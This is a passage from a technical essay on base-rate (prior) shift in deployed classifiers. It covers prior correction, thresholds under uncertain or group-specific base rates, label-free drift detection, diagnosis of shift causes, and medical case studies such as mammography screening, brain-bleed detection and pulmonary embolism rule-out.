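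The model had the same fault on its own benchmark, so the move to a new hospital did not create it. In the benchmark's test set, 5.3% of recordings came from patients with aortic stenosis, but the model's average prediction for the condition was 34.3%. Otabor and colleagues also examined the constants in the model's final layer, which should differ widely between common and rare conditions if the outputs match the real frequencies. All twelve were close to zero, even though the most common condition in the training data was more than sixty times as frequent as the rarest. This fits an implicit prior near 50% for every output. It also explains why the prediction for any heart disease looked well calibrated, since 47.2% of the patients had at least one of the conditions.

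The average predictions are below 50% because most patients are negative and the model gives them lower scores. If the implicit prior is 50%, a patient whose true risk of aortic stenosis is 10% would get a score of about 67%.

With b₀ at 50%, logit(b₀) is zero, so prior correction only adds logit(b). Otabor and colleagues set b to each condition's base rate in the New York training data, which anyone who downloads the model can look up. They compared this correction with Platt scaling fitted to local ultrasound results. Skill in the table is the fraction by which the predictions reduce squared error compared with giving everyone the average risk, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect predictions.

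| Condition | Base rate | Average prediction | After prior correction | Skill after prior correction | Skill after local recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Weak left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% | 0.202 | 0.235 |
| Right ventricular dysfunction | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 0.038 | 0.135 |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% | −0.059 | 0.006 |
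| Any of the eleven | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 0.252 | 0.253 |

For aortic stenosis, the correction worked as well as recalibrating with thousands of local labels. It failed for pericardial effusion, a build-up of fluid around the heart, where predictions were still nearly four times too high on average. Otabor and colleagues found that local recalibration helped most where the local base rate was furthest from the training rate. This makes sense because their correction removes the implicit prior but doesn't adjust for the new hospital's base rate. An operator who knows the local base rate should add its logit instead.

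Neither method can restore lost ranking accuracy. The area under the ROC curve for aortic stenosis fell from 0.859 on the benchmark to 0.783 at the new hospital. Prior shift alone does not change this area, so the two groups of patients, their care or their records must also have differed in some other way.

### What a target base rate leaves open

Tasche studies a common problem in banking. A bank has a model that predicts each borrower's probability of default, a new set of borrowers whose outcomes are still unknown, and an estimate of the share of these borrowers who will default. It wants to adjust the predicted probabilities so that their average matches the estimated share. Many adjustments do this, and each assumes a different kind of shift.

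In Tasche's example, the default rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the new borrowers' scores have a distribution that prior shift could not have produced. Prior correction gives an average default probability of 6.0% instead of the target 5%. The corrected probabilities also imply that the model separates good and bad borrowers much better than before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.930 instead of 0.802. Multiplying every probability by a constant, with a cap at 1, gives the correct average but implies an even less believable area of 0.950. Tasche prefers methods that adjust two parameters to match both the target rate and the original area.

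The choice of method can affect how much capital a bank sets aside, because the capital it must hold is a curved function of each borrower's probability of default. Tasche uses a square root as a simple stand-in for that function, and its average is about 16% lower with prior correction than with the preferred methods. A bank that used prior correction here could therefore hold too little capital.

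These results suggest a check that needs no labels. After prior correction, the operator can average the corrected scores over a large sample of deployment cases. If the average is far from the base rate used in the correction, that rate is wrong, the original scores were miscalibrated, or the shift is not a pure prior shift. The check doesn't work for a base rate estimated by EM, because EM adjusts the rate until the two figures agree.

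A model not trained for the task has no training base rate to use as b₀. Iqbal and colleagues studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list supplied by the user. They used the model's average prediction on unlabelled development cases as b₀, then ran EM. This reduced the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. Using the true class shares as b₀ instead increased the error. On financial news, Jev's error was 0.107 with no correction, 0.089 with its average prediction as b₀, and 0.172 with the true shares. The model over-predicted some classes even without a shift, and EM treated that bias as a change in the base rate.

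This substitute is for cases where no labels exist. Using EchoNext-Mini's average prediction for aortic stenosis on the benchmark, 34%, as b₀ would make the corrected odds about twice as high as using 50%. In Iqbal and colleagues' tests on hate-speech data, EM alone lowered Jev's error from 0.271 to 0.254, but recalibrating on labelled cases before EM lowered it to 0.071. With enough labels, it may be better to replace the model. A classifier trained for the task overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech, but had no clear lead on a 150-class dataset even after training on all 14,939 examples.

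Averages can also hide bad individual cases. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model and measured the error rate among predictions that met it. Averaged over many moderate shifts, the error rate rose by at most 2.3 percentage points for any model, but the worst single shift raised it by 35 points. These shifts came from resampling, so real deployments may be harder.

### When the base rate is uncertain

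The table shows the loss from setting the threshold for the wrong base rate in the running example. Losses are per 10,000 cases, and a miss still counts as 19 false alarms.

| Threshold | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.17 (best for 0.5%) | 688 | 1,228 | 2,308 |
| 1.83 (best for 1%) | 747 | 1,155 | 1,970 |
| 1.47 (best for 2%) | 984 | 1,265 | 1,826 |
| 0.05 (minimax) | 4,817 | 4,817 | 4,817 |
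| Flag nobody | 950 | 1,900 | 3,800 |

Assuming a base rate of 1% when the truth is 2% raises the cost only about 8% above the minimum, and the opposite mistake raises it about 10%. These increases are small because, near the best threshold, the cost of extra misses is almost offset by the savings from fewer false alarms. A larger mistake, such as assuming 2% when the truth is 0.5%, raises the cost by 43% and makes the classifier slightly worse than flagging nobody. A rough estimate is therefore usually good enough for setting the threshold, and a very precise one may not justify the labels it needs.

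Operators who want protection against any base rate can use the minimax threshold, which has the lowest worst-case cost. For any fixed threshold, cost is a straight line in the base rate, so the minimax threshold is the one that makes this line flat. Here it is about 0.05, which would be the best choice if 26% of cases were positive. Its cost is about 4,800 at every base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that is two and a half times the cost of flagging nobody, because the threshold also protects against base rates that no one expects.

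Restricting the range of possible base rates helps. If the operator is sure that the base rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the worst case is always 2%, so the minimax threshold is the best threshold for 2%. A less pessimistic rule limits regret, the extra loss compared with knowing the true rate. A threshold of 1.75 keeps regret to about 91 units per 10,000 at both ends of the range, and to only about 4 at a base rate of 1%.

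The operator can also choose the threshold that minimizes the average cost over the range of base rates. For a fixed threshold, cost is a linear function of the base rate, so the average cost equals the cost at the average base rate. If the base rate is uniformly distributed on the log-odds scale between 0.5% and 2%, its average is 1.08% and the best threshold is 1.78.

In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues propose comparing models by their average net benefit over a range of base rates. The user supplies a cost ratio and the lower and upper limits of the range. At each base rate, the method corrects the scores, applies the cost-based cut-off and calculates net benefit. It spaces the base rates evenly in log odds, so in a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. A formula gives the average without a separate calculation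 for each rate.

This measure favors models that are calibrated on the part of the scale where decisions could change, and doesn't count errors elsewhere. Log loss also averages over base rates, but over such a wide range that Flores and colleagues consider it clinically unhelpful. Because their method resets the decision rule at every base rate, it shows which model would be best for an operator who keeps correcting the scores. It doesn't account for mistakes in estimating the current base rate, which they leave to future work.

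### Groups with different base rates

A deployment population usually contains groups with different base rates. Suppose the bell-curve classifier screens 10,000 people from each of two groups, with base rates of 1% and 5%, and its scores follow the same two curves in both groups. The table compares the best single threshold on the raw scores with a separate threshold for each group. Using separate thresholds is equivalent to correcting each group's scores and applying the same 5% cut-off to everyone.

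| Rule | Base rate | Threshold | Positives missed | Negatives flagged | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1% | 1.27 | 23% | 10.3% | 7% | 1,457 |
| Shared | 5% | 1.27 | 23% | 10.3% | 28% | 3,175 |
| Separate | 1% | 1.83 | 43% | 3.4% | 14% | 1,155 |
| Separate | 5% | 1.00 | 16% | 15.9% | 22% | 3,014 |

With a shared threshold, both groups have the same error rates, but a flag is four times as likely to be correct in the second group. Separate thresholds bring the two precisions closer together and cut the total cost by 10%, but they also make a negative person in the second group almost five times as likely to face a false alarm as one in the first.

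Base rates can also shift separately in each group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* examines how this affects three definitions of fairness: equal error rates, equal flag rates and equal precision. If each group undergoes a pure prior shift and the classifier stays fixed, error rates that were equal across groups stay equal, but flag rates and precision change.

A useful classifier with fixed thresholds generally can't have equal flag rates both before and after such a shift unless the groups' base rates change in exactly the right proportion. An organisation that wants equal flag rates therefore has to keep adjusting its thresholds. In one simulation, two groups' base rates changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, which left a gap of 0.106 between their flag rates. Estimating the new base rates, correcting the scores and choosing new group thresholds reduced this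 gap to 0.020, but also reduced accuracy by about 2% and raised the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15. Choosing group thresholds without correcting the scores reduced the flag-rate gap almost as much, to 0.023.

Error rates stay equal across groups only if the thresholds on the raw scores don't change. An operator who corrects each group's scores but keeps the same probability cut-off changes those thresholds, so equal error rates are no longer guaranteed.

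The argument for group thresholds is that they treat the same risk the same way. A shared raw threshold tends to require too little evidence to flag people in low-rate groups and too much in high-rate groups. Prior correction can fix this by adding a separate constant for each group. If the model uses group membership as a feature, as EchoNext-Mini uses age and sex, its scores may already reflect the groups' different base rates in training. Each constant should then correct only for the change in that group's base rate since training, because adding the whole difference between groups would count the training difference twice.

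The model also has to work equally well in each group. For EchoNext-Mini's overall prediction, the base rate rose from 31.7% in patients under 65 to 69.5% in those aged 80 or older, while the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.773 to 0.732, which the base rates alone can't explain. When Flores and colleagues studied predictions of death in hospital, the model ranked risk more accurately among African American patients than among white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The public dataset contained too few African American patients to generalise from, but the result shows why each group needs its own calibration check before anyone adds a constant.

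The main objection to group thresholds is that they make people bear the consequences of their group's base rate. In the example, a negative person in the 5% group is more likely to be wrongly flagged only because more of the other members are positive. The operator also needs to know everyone's group when making the decision, which may be intrusive or unlawful. Base-rate estimates for small groups are noisy. If labels come mainly from flagged cases, a heavily flagged group's base rate can also look higher than it is, which would lower the group's threshold further.

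The strength of this objection depends on what a flag does. If a flag offers someone a useful medical test, a shared raw threshold denies more help to the group that needs it most, so separate thresholds are easier to defend. If a flag exposes someone to an investigation or a penalty, a 10% saving in total cost is a weak reason to wrongly flag one group's negatives nearly five times as often as the other's.

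## Detecting a change in base rate and ruling out other causes

A corrected threshold stays right only until the base rate changes again. True labels would eventually show the change, but they often arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates an alarm that goes off when precision falls more than 5% below its starting level. The alarm goes off soon after the decline begins if labels are immediate, lags by several steps if they are a week late, and never goes off if they are a month late. The last result was nearly inevitable because a month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but the paper describes a year's delay as more realistic for mental-health outcomes. Precision also falls when positives become rarer, so a drop doesn't show whether the model or the population has changed.

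### Signals that need no labels

The flag rate is the easiest signal to watch, but in the bell-curve example it rises only from 16.5% to 17.2% when the base rate doubles from 1% to 2%. A stricter threshold used only for monitoring makes the change easier to see. The table shows how many deployment cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, assuming the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time and the operator knows the normal results exactly.

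| Signal | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Flag rate at a threshold of 1 | 18,500 |
| Flag rate at a threshold of 2.5 | 6,800 |
| Likelihood-ratio test on perfectly calibrated scores | 4,400 |

The likelihood-ratio test comes from Saerens and colleagues. It takes the base rate b estimated by EM and checks whether b explains the scores significantly better than the old base rate b₀. For each case with an original probability p, it calculates:

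b/b₀ × p + (1 − b)/(1 − b₀) × (1 − p)

For each case, the test calculates how many times as likely the case's features are at the new base rate as at the old one. It then adds up the logarithms of these ratios and doubles the total. If the base rate hasn't changed, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the five cases used earlier to illustrate EM, the result is about 0.3, because five cases are far too few to show a change.

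In a simulation by Saerens and colleagues with test sets of 1,000 cases, the test was significant at the 1% level in all 80 runs where the base rate differed from the training rate of 50%, and in none of the ten where it didn't. The smallest change was ten percentage points, so these results are weak evidence of how well the test detects small changes in a rare class. Saerens and colleagues advise correcting the scores only after a significant result, because an unnecessary correction reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. But the test will detect changes too small to matter if there are enough cases, and it can miss a change that makes the classifier worse than flagging nobody if there are too few.

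Black box shift detection compares the whole distribution of scores with a reference set from before deployment, usually with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of cases below any one score. Under prior shift, the gap equals the change in the base rate multiplied by the classifier's best Youden's index. In the running example, it is only 0.0068 when the base rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Even with a very large reference set, a gap that small becomes significant only at around 40,000 cases. The test is weak here because it depends on the largest gap, which is in the middle of the scores, while rare positives stand out most at the top. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Anderson-Darling test for rare events because it is more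 sensitive to differences at the extremes.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested this kind of detector on two standard sets of small images, each with ten classes. The researchers ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores for each class and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Across many kinds of shift, the detector found 70% of changes with 1,000 new images when it used the full scores, compared with 46% when it used only the predicted classes. Changes in class shares were among the hardest to find. When the researchers removed some or all of the images of one class, the detector found the change 7% of the time with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

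Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. They found a difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes slant differently, but it didn't affect the classifier's accuracy. To find out whether a shift matters, they train a second classifier to separate old cases from new ones, then have experts label the cases that look most typical of the new data. Dolin and colleagues similarly propose separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a stated tolerance. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

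### False alarms and delay

Monitoring means repeating a test, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the results are independent across days.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that never changed. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, sorts each feature into bins and adds up the changes in their shares. At the usual alarm level of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. With ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 per feature, close to the alarm level. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised less than one alarm in 30 days at every batch size. Singh also reports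 that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

A daily test also wastes information, because it doesn't use evidence from earlier days. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence across days. Suppose the bell-curve classifier, with its threshold at 1, receives 3,000 cases a day. At a base rate of 1% it flags about 496 a day, with a standard deviation of 20. If the base rate doubles, the average rises to 517. Each day the operator takes the number of flags, subtracts 506 (the normal average plus half a standard deviation) and adds the result to a running total. If the total becomes negative, the operator resets it to zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. Here are approximate results for three limits, compared with a rule that tests each day separately.

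| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the base rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One day at least 3 standard deviations above normal | 2 years | 40 days |
| Running total above 3 standard deviations | 4 months | 6 days |
| Running total above 4 standard deviations | 11 months | 8 days |
| Running total above 5 standard deviations | 2.6 years | 10 days |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and delays detection by only four more days. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong threshold would do in those four days and what staff must do after each alarm.

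Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and the bets are fair if the hypothesis is true. If the alarm is set at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that a method of this kind raised no false alarms in its benchmark and took about 20% longer to detect real changes. The 5% limit starts again after each alarm, so to limit false alarms over the system's lifetime, the operator has to divide the 5% among the restarts.

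These calculations can fail on real data, because consecutive days are rarely independent and something is usually drifting. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm levels on shuffled versions of real data streams. When it applied those levels to two of the streams in their original order, 68% to 99% of runs had a false alarm, because the features within each class were already changing. Setting the levels on data in its original order removed the false alarms but left almost no ability to detect the fault of interest.

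### Why the cause matters

The flag rate alone isn't enough to identify a doubling of the base rate, because the small rise that follows could also come from a drift of just 0.03 in the average score of negatives, perhaps after a software update or a change of camera.

Prior correction can do serious damage if the operator mistakes another change for a base-rate shift. Suppose a new scanner raises every score by 0.5 while the base rate stays at 1%. The flag rate at a threshold of 1 jumps to 31%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of 23%. With a miss still counted as 19 false alarms, the operator would lower the decision threshold from 1.83 to 0.14, when it should rise to 2.33. The resulting errors would be equivalent to about 6,400 false alarms per 10,000 cases, compared with about 1,390 if the operator left the threshold alone and 1,900 if they flagged nobody.

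Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a procedure for finding the cause without labels from the deployment population. It uses a labelled reference set and two kinds of test. One is black box shift detection on the model's scores. The other compares the images themselves, using numerical summaries from a separate neural network trained without any diagnostic labels. The steps are:

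1. Run both tests on the reference and deployment images. If neither finds a significant difference after a Bonferroni correction, stop.
2. Estimate the deployment base rate from the model's scores.
3. Resample the labelled reference set so that it has this base rate.
4. Compare the image summaries again. If the difference is no longer significant, the diagnosis is a change in base rate.
5. If a difference remains, the images have changed too. Compare the scores again. If they differed before resampling and no longer do, the diagnosis is a mixture of both changes. Otherwise only the images have changed.

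The paper mistakenly defines a prevalence shift as one that preserves P(y|x), the probability of disease given the image. If P(y|x) stayed fixed, calibrated scores would remain correct and need no prior correction. A prevalence shift actually preserves P(x|y), the distribution of images given disease status. The mistake doesn't affect the procedure, which resamples the reference set by label and so already assumes that P(x|y) is fixed. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledged the error when a reviewer of the 2025 conference version questioned the definition.

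They tested the procedure on two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and one of retinal photographs combined from three sources. By resampling, they changed the share of each diagnosis, the proportion of women, the mix of scanners or the source of the photographs. They repeated each experiment 200 times with new samples. The two tests found different things. On PadChest, one of the X-ray collections, with 1,000 deployment images, the detection rates were:

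| What changed | Test on scores | Test on images |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Proportion of women | 5% | 100% |
| Scanner | 75% | 100% |

Together, the two tests had an average detection rate of nearly 100%. The full procedure correctly identified a pure change in base rate 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For scanner and source changes, it was right 89% of the time with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. Mixed changes were harder to identify, with 85% accuracy using 1,000 images, and accuracy on PadChest was only about 75%.

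These results are encouraging, but the diagnosis is least reliable when the images change only slightly. Step 4 attributes the shift to the base rate when it detects no remaining difference, but a small sample may not reveal one. A shift confined to a rare class would be especially easy to miss, because the sample would contain very few positives. The base-rate estimate in step 2 also assumes prior shift, so a change in the images can distort the resampled reference set. One reviewer doubted that the method could distinguish a real shift from a model that generalises poorly, and another noted that the experiments did not test whether the diagnosis led to a better correction.

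A change can also fall between the two categories, as when a disease becomes more common mainly in its mild form. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* handles this by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and assuming that only their shares have changed. This assumption is weaker than prior shift, but a new scanner would violate it too.

### Google's mammography system in London

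In the UK's breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Google developed an AI system that could replace the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of the system. The first evaluated it on 115,973 past screenings from five services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The second ran it at 12 sites in two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. It analysed mammograms from 9,266 women, but its decisions didn't affect their care.

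Each service's threshold came from its older data. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at the first service and 12.3% at the second, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

More cancer can't explain the excess. In the older data, counting only cancers found at screening, the system had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.9%. For those rates to produce the new recall rates, 6.3% and 7.5% of the women would need to have cancer, or about 86 of the 1,358 women at the first service before the threshold changed and about 174 of the 2,320 at the second. Over the whole study, the services found 23 and 50 cancers, or 0.71% and 0.83% of the women, about the same as in the older data. These counts leave out cancers that the readers missed, but even after 39 months of follow-up, only 1.7% of women in the older data had cancer. The false-positive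 rate must therefore have roughly doubled.

The area under the ROC curve, measured for each breast, was 0.98 in both the old and new data. A change in base rate would also leave the area unchanged, so this result doesn't rule one out. It suggests that the system still ranked cancers well and that a higher threshold could remove many of the extra recalls.

The most likely cause is newer equipment. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues name this machine as one source of the shift, along with changes in the mix of women and in the human readers. The readers had become less likely to recall healthy women, which would widen the gap between human and AI recall rates but couldn't raise the AI's rate.

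They raised the threshold to bring the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's and keep the predicted number of cases sent to arbitration below 2.5 times the usual level. The first reader's recall rate was 4.7% at both services. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, just meeting the recall target, but only to 10% at the second, which missed it. An automatic prior correction would have counted the extra recalls as extra cancers and lowered the threshold, causing still more recalls.

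Using the recall rate as a guide made a quick response possible. With 1,358 women, the 95% confidence interval around 11.3% runs from about 9.6% to 13%, so chance was very unlikely to explain the excess. But Kelly and colleagues found large week-to-week swings in both AI and human results. The first service found only two or three cancers a week, far too few to show whether sensitivity had changed. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which that service would need more than a year to find.

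Their rule would also be wrong if cancer really became more common, since the AI should then recall more women. Comparing the AI with human readers gives some protection, because the readers would probably recall more women too. The comparison doesn't help if the readers' habits change, as happened here.

### Updating the base rate continuously

Some methods update their estimate of the base rate continually, without waiting for an alarm. The method in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) works in rounds, each with a small batch of unlabelled cases. In every round, it uses BBSE to estimate the current class shares, weights the original labelled data to match and adjusts the model slightly.

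They compare its total loss with that of an ideal operator who knows the best model for every round. The extra loss over T rounds grows no faster than V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum of all the changes in class shares from one round to the next. The average extra loss per round is therefore at most proportional to the cube root of V/T. If the class shares change an eighth as fast, this limit halves, and if they settle down, it shrinks towards zero. Wu and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee for their method only relative to the best single model for the whole period, which may be bad for much of it. The newer method works without V being known in advance, because it runs several learners that adapt at different speeds and combines them.

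Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, use an online version of EM that updates the estimate after every case, and find that faster adaptation makes the estimate less accurate. A moving average of the flag rate shows why. In the running example with a threshold of 2.5, if each new case has a weight of 1/5,000, the base-rate estimate has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, and the average takes about 3,500 cases to move halfway to its new level after a sudden change. With a weight of 1/500, it takes about 350 cases, but the standard error is 1 percentage point, as large as the base rate.

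Both methods assume that P(x|y) never changes, and their guarantees apply only if that holds. In the scanner example, an online estimator's estimate of the base rate would drift from 1% to 23% without raising an alarm, and the estimator would keep lowering the threshold as it did. An online estimator can also hide missed positives. If spammers find a wording that the filter misses, the operator would see an apparent fall in spam when the filter needs retraining.

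An online method therefore needs checks that don't depend on its own estimate. The operator can keep the original reference set and rerun the test on image or text features as the estimate moves. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest rerunning it on a rolling window of recent cases. The operator can also set limits on the estimate and require a random audit before the system moves the estimate past them. The audit can be small when the error is large. Among 50 random cases, a base rate of 23% would produce about 11 positives, while a base rate of 1% would produce no more than one positive 91% of the time.

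## Medical triage as disease becomes rarer or more common

Every correction so far relies on sensitivity and the false-positive rate staying the same when the base rate changes. Medicine is a good place to check this, because researchers have tried the same diagnostic tools in general practices, emergency departments and specialist hospitals. In practice the two rates often vary, in a fairly predictable direction, although teaching texts often treat them as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as "inherently stable", while conceding that study design and population can make them vary.

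### Spectrum effects

A referral hospital sees more advanced disease than a general clinic. Advanced disease is easier to detect, so a test's sensitivity tends to be higher there. The hospital's patients without the disease are also sicker, and many have a similar condition that sets off the test, which lowers specificity. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, call this variation in test performance between groups of patients the spectrum effect.

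The effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7 mmol/L, and every measurement contains some error. A test rarely misclassifies someone whose true level is 4 or 12, but it often misclassifies people close to 7. The error rates therefore depend on how many people are near the cutoff. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population whose average level changed while the cutoff stayed fixed. As disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30 percentage points over the whole range. Because the mix of mild and severe cases changes along with the base rate, this isn't prior shift.

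How researchers recruit patients can have a similar effect. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Bayes' rule then gives a precision of 78%. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a precision of 50%. Both calculations use the 10% base rate, but only the second uses error rates from the kind of patients the doctor sees.

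Referral also changes specificity. *Test accuracy of faecal calprotectin for inflammatory bowel disease* examined 5,970 stool tests ordered by UK general practitioners. The tests correctly flagged 195 patients and wrongly flagged 2,219, a precision of 8.1%. Specificity was 61.5% overall but lower among the 52% of patients whom the doctors referred, because most of those they didn't refer were true negatives. If the doctors had referred every patient with a positive result, specificity in the referred group would have been about 24%. A hospital that measured the same test's accuracy on its own patients would therefore find a lower specificity.

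### How much the error rates move

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, covering 416 studies in total. Prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in eight of the 23. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no overall trend. Some changes were much larger. In studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

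A later analysis of 6,909 studies from Cochrane reviews found that as disease prevalence rose, sensitivity tended to rise and specificity tended to fall. The odds of detecting a patient with the disease were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence quarter of studies as in the lowest, and the odds of clearing a patient without it were 0.47 times as high.

Under these trends, prior correction makes positive results look too weak and negative results too reassuring when a test moves to a setting where the disease is rarer. Suppose a hospital where 40% of patients have a disease measures a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a clinic with a prevalence of 5% adopts the test. If the error rates stayed fixed, as prior correction assumes, precision in the clinic would be 49%. The average trend in the first analysis would raise specificity to about 97.5%, so precision would be 65%,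 or 62% if sensitivity also fell to 80%. That fall in sensitivity would double the chance that a patient with a negative result has the disease, from 0.55% to about 1.1%.

Building the average trend into the correction formula would be a mistake, because both analyses compared different studies, and severity of disease, referral habits or flaws in the reference diagnosis could explain the association. Some tools hardly change. *Development and external validation of a faecal immunochemical test-based prediction model* found that a bowel-cancer score caught 89% of cancers both in patients referred by general practitioners and in those referred by hospital doctors, with specificities of 76% and 80%. All of these patients were already due to have a colonoscopy, which may have made the two groups more alike. An operator who can't tell how a tool will behave needs labelled local cases from both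 classes.

### Bleeding in the brain

Hospitals use AI to find CT scans that show bleeding inside the skull and move them up the radiologist's queue. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies. Commercial systems had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%, and research algorithms had 89.0% and 92.6%. The table applies Bayes' rule to these pooled rates. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who have no bleed.

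| Prevalence | Precision, commercial | Precision, research | Negative predictive value, commercial | Negative predictive value, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 20% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 8% | 61% | 51% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 15% | 76% | 68% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| 36% | 91% | 87% | 94.4% | 93.7% |

Alhasan and colleagues report a precision of 49.6% to 60.8% for unselected emergency patients, which fits a prevalence of just under 8%. Precision rises above 85% in high-risk groups, such as trauma patients, where 35% to 37% have a bleed. They suggest that doctors could then start urgent treatment while waiting for the radiologist. But about one in 18 unflagged patients in these groups has a bleed, compared with one in 109 at a prevalence of 8%. Moving unflagged scans to the back of the queue is therefore much riskier for trauma patients than for unselected emergency patients.

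Sensitivity also depends on the mix of bleeds. Commercial systems detect 94.8% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 83.5% of subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and the skull. If bleeds within the brain tissue fell from 80% of cases to 20% and subdural bleeds made up the rest, sensitivity would drop from about 93% to 86%, whatever the prevalence. A system could therefore detect a smaller share of bleeds in a trauma unit than in a general emergency department, even if the trauma unit had more of them.

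Performance was also worse in clinical use than in benchmark studies. For commercial systems, sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points lower and specificity 3.2 points lower. At a prevalence of 8%, the precision of a product that matched the pooled rates on a benchmark and then declined by this much would fall from 61% to 47%. This estimate is rough because it compares different studies instead of following the same product from benchmark to hospital.

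### When disease becomes more common

In an epidemic or a specialist clinic, the threshold may be too high. Suppose the bell-curve classifier's base rate rises from 1% to 10% while the threshold stays at 1.83. The classifier still misses 43% of positives, but this now means 431 people in every 10,000 instead of 43. An unflagged person's chance of having the disease rises from 0.45% to 4.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.63 would cut the misses to 85 and add about 2,100 false alarms. If a miss still counts as 19 false alarms, the weighted total of errors would fall by more than half.

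*Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) shows this happening with real patients. It combines the individual records of 35,248 people with a suspected clot in the lungs, drawn from 23 studies. Under one of the methods tested, a doctor can rule out a clot without a blood test or scan if PERC, an eight-item checklist, and a standard risk rule both indicate low risk.

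| | Emergency patients who came on their own | Patients whom another doctor had referred |
|---|---|---|
| Average prevalence | 7% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Specificity | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| Share of patients ruled out | 21% | 10% |
| Clots among those ruled out | 1.1% | 6.0% |

The checklist was more sensitive in the referred patients, yet a negative result was less trustworthy. Had the error rates stayed at their emergency-department values, a prevalence of 20% would have given a clot rate of about 4.6% among those ruled out. Prevalence alone therefore accounts for most of the increase. But the same forecast has the checklist ruling out 19% of referred patients, almost twice the real share, because it doesn't allow for the fall in specificity. (The study estimated each figure with a separate model, so they don't fit together exactly.)

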